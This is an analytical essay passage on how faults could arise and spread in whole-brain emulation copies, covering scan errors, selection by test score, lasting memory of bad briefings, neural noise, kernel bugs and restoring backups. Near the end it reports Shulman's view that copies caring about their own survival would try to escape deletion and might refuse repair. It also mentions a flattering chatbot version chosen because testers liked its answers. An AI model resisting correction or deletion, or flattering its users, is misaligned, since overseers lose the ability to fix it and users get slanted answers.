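Shulman points out that copies would begin with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved version. If the scanned person panicked when blamed for something, every copy probably would too. An undiagnosed illness could also pass to all of them if the emulation included the biological processes behind it. As with a glitch token, either fault would be present from the start but might not show until something triggered it.

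The scan could add faults that the person never had. Electron microscopes show wiring well, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that they reveal little about the chemicals neurons release or the receptors that detect them, so engineers would have to infer these. If the software traced one branch of a neuron wrongly, the error would affect copies of one person, but a wrong rule for a whole type of neuron would affect copies of everyone scanned with that software. Similarly, the seahorse failure affected chatbots from different companies.

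Sandberg and Bostrom expect a memory gap in every copy. A scan records the brain's structure but not its activity at the time, so the emulation would probably not remember the period just before the scan. They don't think this would destroy the person's identity, because people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity.

A fault from the scan would be hard to reverse, because there would be no earlier version of the emulation and engineers couldn't scan the brain again after destroying it. They could correct a tracing error by tracing the original images again, if anyone had kept them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the images of one human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model detailed enough to include the neurons' electrical properties would need about 10,000 terabytes. The images would therefore take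 up at least 200,000 times as much space as the model. Even compressed by a factor of 128, the best that Zanichelli and colleagues report, they would take up 16 to 22 million terabytes, so an operator might well delete them before anyone discovered a tracing error.

### Training the template

Shulman suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and using the best as the template for the next generation. Employers could also edit the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most such edits to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, though a few might make them more productive.

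Choosing the best of many copies by test score can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 copies have the same ability, worth 70 points on a test, and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score would be about 80 on average. An employer who copied the top scorer would get no more ability than any other copy has, and would also reproduce anything else it had picked up in training, such as a habit of pleasing examiners. OpenAI made a related mistake when it chose the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users in a test preferred its answers.

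A state saved before the training would allow a rollback, and new copies could start from it immediately. Copies already at work would still have the training, and some might have been using it for years.

### Briefings that stay in memory

Once an operator deletes a bad line from a system prompt, a chatbot's next conversation starts without it. A bad briefing would be nearly as easy to undo for emulation copies not yet made. The employer could go back to the state saved before the briefing, teach one copy the correct facts and make the rest from that copy. Copies already running would remember the bad briefing even after it was corrected. If a company wrongly told 1,000 copies that a supplier had been cheating it and withdrew the claim a week later, some might still distrust the supplier, and some would have to explain angry letters they had already written.

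Memory would also let an emulation, unlike a chatbot, stay corrected after a conversation ended and tell the other copies about the correction.

### Faulty senses

An emulation would perceive the world through a simulated body, much as an image model receives a user's request through a prompt rewriter. If a fault in simulated hearing changed the words of a request, the copy would act on the changed words and might never learn what the speaker had said.

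An emulation would have an advantage over a chatbot in noticing faults, because it could remember how things used to be. If a software update made red look brown, many copies would probably complain within minutes. A copy whose colours had been wrong since the scan might also notice, because it would still have the original person's memories. Copies would be more likely to miss a gradual change.

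Copies might not recover immediately after a repair, however. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss attaching an emulated brain to a generic spinal cord instead of the person's own. They think the brain might adapt, but that this could take months of experienced time, as rehabilitation does. A copy that had adapted to a faulty body might need to adapt again after engineers fixed it. Some failures would do damage sooner, since Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

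### Random noise and one extra spike

An emulation has no program that picks tokens, but brains are noisy, and it may need to reproduce that noise. When a spike, the brief electrical pulse neurons use to communicate, arrives at a synapse, the synapse may or may not release its chemical signal. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) reports that for one kind of connection in rat cortex, the chance of release is about 50 per cent in tissue slices and an estimated 10 per cent in the living animal.

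A program could imitate such a synapse by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and releasing the signal if the number is below 0.1. If a bug made the generator return only numbers above 0.2, the synapse would never release the signal. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that ordinary pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates by a fixed rule, should be good enough if the sequence takes long enough to repeat. They are discussing a working generator, so their argument doesn't apply to a broken one.

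Nolte and colleagues tested how much the particular random numbers matter in a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state, then resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, they had no detectable similarity.

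They then gave both runs the same random numbers and added one extra spike to one of them. The runs still drifted apart, though more slowly at first. A tiny electric current, which initially shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually had a similar effect. Small differences can grow because an extra spike changes the timing of other neurons, which then affect more neurons. Rounding differences between two types of chip would probably be enough to start this process, just as they can change a chatbot's answer at temperature zero.

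So two copies of an emulation would almost never have the same spikes for long, even if they had started from the same file. This doesn't mean that they would behave differently. Three findings bear on the difference:

- In the same model, signals like those that arrive from the senses made neurons fire at reliable times, to within milliseconds, despite the chaos. The number of spikes each neuron produced per second also varied much less than the rapid drift might suggest.
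- Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The responses varied less than purely random spikes would, often by as little as is theoretically possible.
- Rodents can detect when an experimenter stimulates a single neuron in the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch, as *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes. The stimulation was a rapid train of spikes, which is a much larger disturbance than one extra spike.

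The first two findings suggest that a brain can respond reliably to the world even though its detailed activity is unpredictable. The third shows that a disturbance in one cell can sometimes affect behaviour. None of them measures how often a single extra spike changes a decision, and the rat model does not include behaviour.

Sandberg and Bostrom ask that an emulation stay within the range of what the original would have done with the same noise, not that it match the original spike for spike. By that standard, different random numbers or slightly different rounding in each copy would not be faults. As with chatbot servers, a disagreement between two copies would not show that either was broken.

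### Wrong arithmetic that the brain learns from

One way to judge how precise an emulation's arithmetic must be is to compare the gaps between the voltages it can store with the brain's background noise. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of brain activity at tens of microvolts, or hundredths of a millivolt. If a program stores voltages over a range of 100 millivolts, 8 bits give it 256 values about 0.4 millivolts apart, which is well above the noise. With 16 bits the values are about 0.0015 millivolts apart, which is well below it.

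A kernel bug can do harm even if its errors are small, because they may all go in the same direction. When a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, each with an independent random error of about 1 per cent, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.01 per cent. But if a faulty kernel makes every input 1 per cent too strong, the total is also 1 per cent too strong. In a brain that depends on a balance between signals that excite neurons and those that inhibit them, an error in only one of the two could matter a great deal.

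The larger difference from a chatbot is that the emulated brain would go on learning from the wrong results. Brains store much of what they learn by strengthening and weakening synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues include such changes in their minimum requirements for an emulation. In a much simplified example, a synapse has a strength of 1. It gains 0.001 each time the two neurons it connects fire together, and loses 0.1 a day through disuse. If they fire together 100 times a day, its strength stays the same. Now a faulty kernel makes them fire together 150 times a day:

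| | Gain | Loss | Strength at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| First day with the fault | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Second day with the fault | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| First day after the repair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The kernel is correct again on the last day, but the synapse is still too strong. A real brain can rebalance overactive synapses, so some damage might fade. An emulation would be exposed to this kind of lasting damage for as long as it ran, whereas a chatbot's weights are exposed only during training.

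### Restoring a saved mind

The most complete repair would be to restore a state saved before the fault. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the software around an emulation to make backups. They estimate that one model would take 10,000 terabytes, so saving 1,000 copies in full would take 10 million terabytes. Storing only the changes since the last backup would take less.

Restoration would also remove everything a copy had learned since the backup, good or bad. If 1,000 copies receive a harmful briefing on day 10 and the operator discovers the problem on day 30, going back costs 20,000 days of experience. If emulations ran faster than people, as Shulman expects, the loss would be greater. OpenAI took about five days to replace the flattering GPT-4o. At 100 times human speed, an emulation would live through 500 days in that time. (Early emulations might instead run more slowly than people, if computing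 power were scarce.)

The letters, agreements and friendships from the lost period would still exist. A restored copy would find work it had finished but not know why it had done it that way, much like Claude Code after the caching bug removed its earlier reasoning. An emulation could keep a diary to fill such gaps, but a diary written during the fault might pass the fault on to the restored copy.

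People disagree about whether restoration would kill someone. On one view, which Shulman traces to a 1994 article by the economist Robin Hanson, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Shulman also cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies.

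The survey gives only limited support for restoring a backup. The person who steps out of the machine remembers everything up to the moment of departure, while a restored copy does not. The comparison with a night out is closer, but it is less convincing the longer the lost period is. Someone who lost 500 days might have lost a marriage, a new language or a change of mind about something important.

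A fault could also affect whether a copy consents to repair. Shulman expects members of a superorganism to accept deletion, but expects copies that care mainly about their own survival to try to escape it. A copy whose training has made it distrust its employer may refuse repair because of that distrust, or because the distrust is justified. The saved version might agree to the restoration, but it would be agreeing to the deletion of someone with experiences it never had.

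An operator could avoid the worst of this by pausing the faulty copy and storing it instead of deleting it, which would take storage space but leave the decision open. It could also leave the copy running and try to correct the fault through conversation, retraining or simulated drugs. These methods would preserve more of the copy's life but remove the fault less reliably. All of this assumes that an emulation would have experiences that matter morally. Sandberg and Bostrom set the question of consciousness aside. If emulations had no experiences, restoring one would be closer to an ordinary rollback.

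### Whether copies would grow apart

Copies that lived for a long time would come to differ in more than the timing of their spikes. They would have different jobs, friends and memories, and Shulman notes that their values might change too. These differences could limit a shared failure. Suppose all copies start with the same false belief, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per day of finding out the truth. After 69 days, about half would still believe it ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$), whereas chatbots with fixed weights would all still have the error.

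The chances might not be independent, though, because copies that talked to one another could spread the correction quickly or reassure each other that the belief was true. A person might find it especially hard to doubt something that 1,000 versions of themselves agree on. A trait such as panic under blame might also survive decades of different experiences, as it can in people.

Employers might also prevent copies from growing apart. Shulman suggests deleting them after a short time, before their values can drift, and replacing them with new ones from the same saved state. This would make emulations much more like chatbots. Employers could easily withdraw a bad briefing, because the copies it had affected would soon be deleted. But a fault in the saved state would return with every replacement, and no copy would have time to outgrow it.

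One of Shulman's examples is a team of inspectors who check that countries are complying with a treaty, and who regularly return to saved states so that they can't pass on secrets. If all the inspectors were copies of one person who tended to overlook a certain kind of evidence, they would overlook it at every inspection. Shulman's teams would combine copies of different people because the countries don't trust one another. This mix would also make a shared blind spot less likely, unless the scanning software used for all of them had caused it.
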